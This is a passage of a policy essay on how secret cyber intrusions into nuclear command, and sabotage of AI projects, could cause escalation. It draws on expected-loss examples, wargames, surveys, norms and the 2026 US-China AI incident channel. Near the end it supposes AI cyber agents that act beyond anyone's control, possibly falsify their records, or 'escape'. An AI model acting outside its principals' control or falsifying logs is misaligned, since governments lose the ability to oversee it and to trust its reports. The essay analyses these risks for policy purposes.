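Suppose states A and B are in a crisis. Winning is worth 10 to A and 20 to B, and each would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. A should therefore run at most about a 1 per cent risk of war, and B about 2 per cent. If both know this, both expect A to give way first.

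Now suppose A has secretly entered B's command system and is 90 per cent sure that it can stop B's missiles from launching. If the missiles failed, war would cost A 50. A's expected loss from war falls to 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 1,000, or 145, so A is willing to run a risk of nearly 7 per cent. A expects B to give way. B doesn't know about the intrusion and still expects A to give way, so neither backs down.

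The cyber commitment problem keeps A from ending this misunderstanding by telling B what it has done. B might notice that A is unusually stubborn, but A would behave in much the same way if it were bluffing, so B may take another step to test A.

The result in this example depends heavily on A's confidence in its attack. If the attack has only a 50 per cent chance of working, A's expected loss from war is 525 and it should run a risk of no more than about 1.9 per cent. That is slightly less than B should run, so A should give way first after all. But A can't properly test an attack on a live nuclear command system without risking discovery or war, so it may not learn that its estimate of 90 per cent was too optimistic.

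Many analysts worry more about an intrusion that the victim discovers than about one that stays hidden. Stephen Cimbala, whom Gartzke and Lindsay discuss, suggests that a government whose warning systems suddenly fail might launch first instead of waiting. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that this could happen, but they consider an undiscovered intrusion more dangerous. They point out that bad news about the balance of power might also persuade the victim to compromise.

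Their analysis turns on whether a state can carry out such an intrusion, whether the victim can detect it and whether the victim can repair the damage. The likely outcomes, inferred from the argument above, are:

| What happens to B's command system | What A believes | What B believes | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fails to get in, and knows it | B can retaliate | B can retaliate | The ordinary risks of a nuclear crisis |
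| A gets in and B doesn't notice | B probably can't retaliate | B can retaliate | Both expect the other to yield |
| A gets in and B notices but can't repair it | B probably can't retaliate | B may soon be defenceless | B launches early, though it may instead give way |
| A gets in and B secretly repairs it | B probably can't retaliate | B can retaliate | A attacks, wrongly expecting no answer |

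An intruder may also feel pressure to use its access in a very large attack. Gartzke and Lindsay doubt that the United States would have used CANOPY WING, the Cold War programme for disrupting Soviet command, without also striking Soviet nuclear forces. A blinded enemy would eventually recover and expect the worst. It would also learn how the Americans had blinded it, so the method would probably work only once.

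### What players and survey respondents did

Because nobody can test these arguments in a real nuclear crisis, Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer used a wargame, which they reported in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). Its 580 players worked in teams, each acting as a national security cabinet. Some teams learned that they had a secret cyber weapon against the enemy's nuclear command, some learned that their own command was vulnerable, some learned both, and some learned neither.

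Vulnerable teams did not rush to use nuclear weapons, which is evidence against the fear that a state's doubt about its own systems leads directly to a first strike. Confidence in the secret weapon was more dangerous because it encouraged teams to attack the enemy's nuclear forces. Some vulnerable teams responded by automating the decision to launch or delegating it to lower commanders, which could make an accidental launch more likely.

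These findings fit Gartzke and Lindsay's account of the attacker quite well, but they are less informative about the victim. Reddie, Booth and colleagues explain in *Wargames as Data* (2023) that the players had nuclear and cyber expertise, but they faced a scripted enemy, and their choices in the opening round did not change what happened in the next. The game could therefore show an overconfident attacker, but not an unaware opponent deciding to push back.

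Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano ran another game, with more than 250 participants, including students, officials and military officers. They varied whether the crisis began with a cyberattack and whether players could respond with one. They concluded that cyber options tended to give players a way to respond without escalating. Here too the enemy was scripted, so players never faced the consequences of an enemy misreading their response.

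Surveys also suggest that the public would show some restraint. In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Schneider asked Americans about hypothetical attacks on the United States, varying whether the enemy used cyber or other means. Respondents were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack, even when they judged the harm comparable. This may make it easier for a leader to hold back. However, the respondents were not responsible for a country's security, and losing an AI project that a government thinks vital is a different kind of harm from those they considered.

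Games about AI itself are less reassuring. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes one, Intelligence Rising, in which teams usually play governments and technology companies. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI, and the game's developers said this concern had been rising. The game shows that ordinary players can imagine such an attack, but it isn't evidence of how often a real government would order one.

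Players also bring their own assumptions. In SIGNAL, an earlier game by Reddie and colleagues, players treated the large country at the top of the map as Russia and the region to its west as Europe, though neither was labeled that way on the board. A player who expects the United States and China to fight over AI may act out that expectation.

### Would the record of restraint hold for an AI project?

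In practice, cyber operations have rarely led to war, and some have replaced a more violent response. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off air strikes and American forces reportedly attacked Iranian computer systems. Israel did bomb a building in Gaza in May 2019 that it said housed Hamas hackers, but the two sides were already exchanging rockets and air strikes.

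Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan argue in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019) that this pattern has practical causes. Severe cyberattacks take a long time to prepare, their effects are uncertain, and a state often lacks the right access when it wants to retaliate. Gartzke and Lindsay add that the attackers in the Stuxnet and Ukrainian grid cases were stronger than their victims, probed for years and limited the damage. The record may therefore partly reflect states' choice of operations they expect to get away with.

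Even if none of the 429 operations in the largest dataset described earlier caused a war, the risk could still be high enough to worry about. If the operations were independent and equally risky, the chance of war could be as high as about 0.7 per cent per operation, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Most of the operations were also very different from an attack on a project that a government considers vital. If, for illustration, only 30 resembled one, the same calculation would allow a risk of nearly 10 per cent each.

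A state whose AI project is sabotaged could be under more pressure than Iran was to respond quickly and forcefully. Iran could replace its centrifuges, but a state that loses months in a close AI race may believe it has lost the race. It may also expect more attacks and have little time to find out who is responsible. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a fear that if AI changes military power, altered perceptions of the balance between states could cause unintended escalation.

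The means of attack may matter as much as the target. Corrupting a training run kills nobody, leaves the data centre standing, and may let the victim's government pretend that nothing happened. Past restraint is a fairly good guide to how a state would respond to that, but a poor guide to how it would respond to a missile strike or a covert campaign that continues until the project fails. The evidence of restraint is therefore strongest for the steps on MAIM's escalation ladder that are least likely to stop a determined rival.

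### Putting some targets off limits

The simplest way to reduce the nuclear danger would be for states to leave one another's nuclear command systems alone, but a promise to do so would be hard to verify. As James Acton has warned, the satellites and communication links used for nuclear command may also serve conventional forces, so a state could damage nuclear command while trying only to win a conventional battle.

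A state could adopt the rule out of self-interest, without trusting any other state. In the example above, A gained from the intrusion only if the attack worked and B backed down. If A was wrong about either, its confidence led it into a nuclear war. Gartzke and Lindsay recommend making nuclear forces more transparent, since states that judge each other's strength correctly are less likely to misjudge a crisis. But an intelligence agency that has spent years getting into a rival's command system will have good arguments for staying, and may not tell the diplomats about the access.

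There is already an international norm on damaging infrastructure. In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts, including Americans, Russians and Chinese, agreed that states should not break their obligations under international law by intentionally damaging critical infrastructure that serves the public. That December, the General Assembly called on states to follow the group's report. The same month, hackers whom the United States later identified as Russian military intelligence officers cut off power to parts of Ukraine.

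The norm against damaging critical infrastructure is voluntary, and it forbids less than it may seem to. Volt Typhoon's footholds have not damaged anything, so China could say that it has followed the norm while benefiting from the threat. An AI laboratory might not count as critical infrastructure, though the power station that supplies it probably would. A threat to black out a rival's cities clearly conflicts with the norm, and a state that makes one can hardly invoke the norm when someone threatens its own grid. Still, an agreed rule gives third states a reason to condemn an attack, which may make attacking slightly less attractive.

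### The American and Chinese incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to continue talks on the risks and benefits of AI. They had held the first round that month during their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements in which the White House promised another exchange "by November" and the Chinese government promised one "in November".

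That exchange had not yet taken place in late November. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported that the two governments had confirmed it for 27 November. In an essay for the Chinese news outlet Caixin on 24 November, Gilad Abiri urged the governments to discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This would go further than the November 2024 understanding between Joe Biden and Xi, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese account referred in general terms to keeping AI under human control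 and mentioned no limits on military systems. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

The agreement also leaves a large gap for covert sabotage. A hidden operation by an intelligence agency might not count as a major military operation. And an official who approves the launch of an autonomous cyber agent has been involved, even if nobody controls what the agent does afterwards.

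The incident channel is more relevant because it could help a government explain that an attack was an accident. Its details were still unsettled in November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary citing people involved in the talks, lists questions for the November round, including what counts as a major risk, how soon a government must report an incident and what happens if it doesn't.

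A government can't report an accident it hasn't heard about. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says the US and China would first need to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. He expects the channel's survival in tense periods to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution says in the same report that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

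The victim may not believe even a prompt message. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, points out that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Suppose the victim thinks an accident and an attack equally likely. An innocent government would always call the intrusion an accident, and a guilty one might do so 80 per cent of the time. The claim should then raise the victim's estimate of the chance of an accident only from 50 to 56 per cent.

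Actions would persuade the victim more than words. Suppose the government also shut the agents down within an hour and handed over their records, and that a guilty government would do this only 20 per cent of the time. The victim's confidence that the incident was an accident would then rise to 83 per cent. The government can take these steps only if it can stop its agents and has records they haven't falsified.

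Earlier cases show that a communication channel helps only if governments are willing to use it. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended an existing line between them to cyber incidents, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used it to warn Moscow against interfering in the US presidential election. But in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart shortly after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) therefore want Washington and Beijing to get into the habit of talking before they need to.

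A state that relies on threats of covert sabotage has a reason to pass off its attacks as accidents. A rival that knows this will give less weight to the state's report that an AI agent escaped, even when the report is honest.
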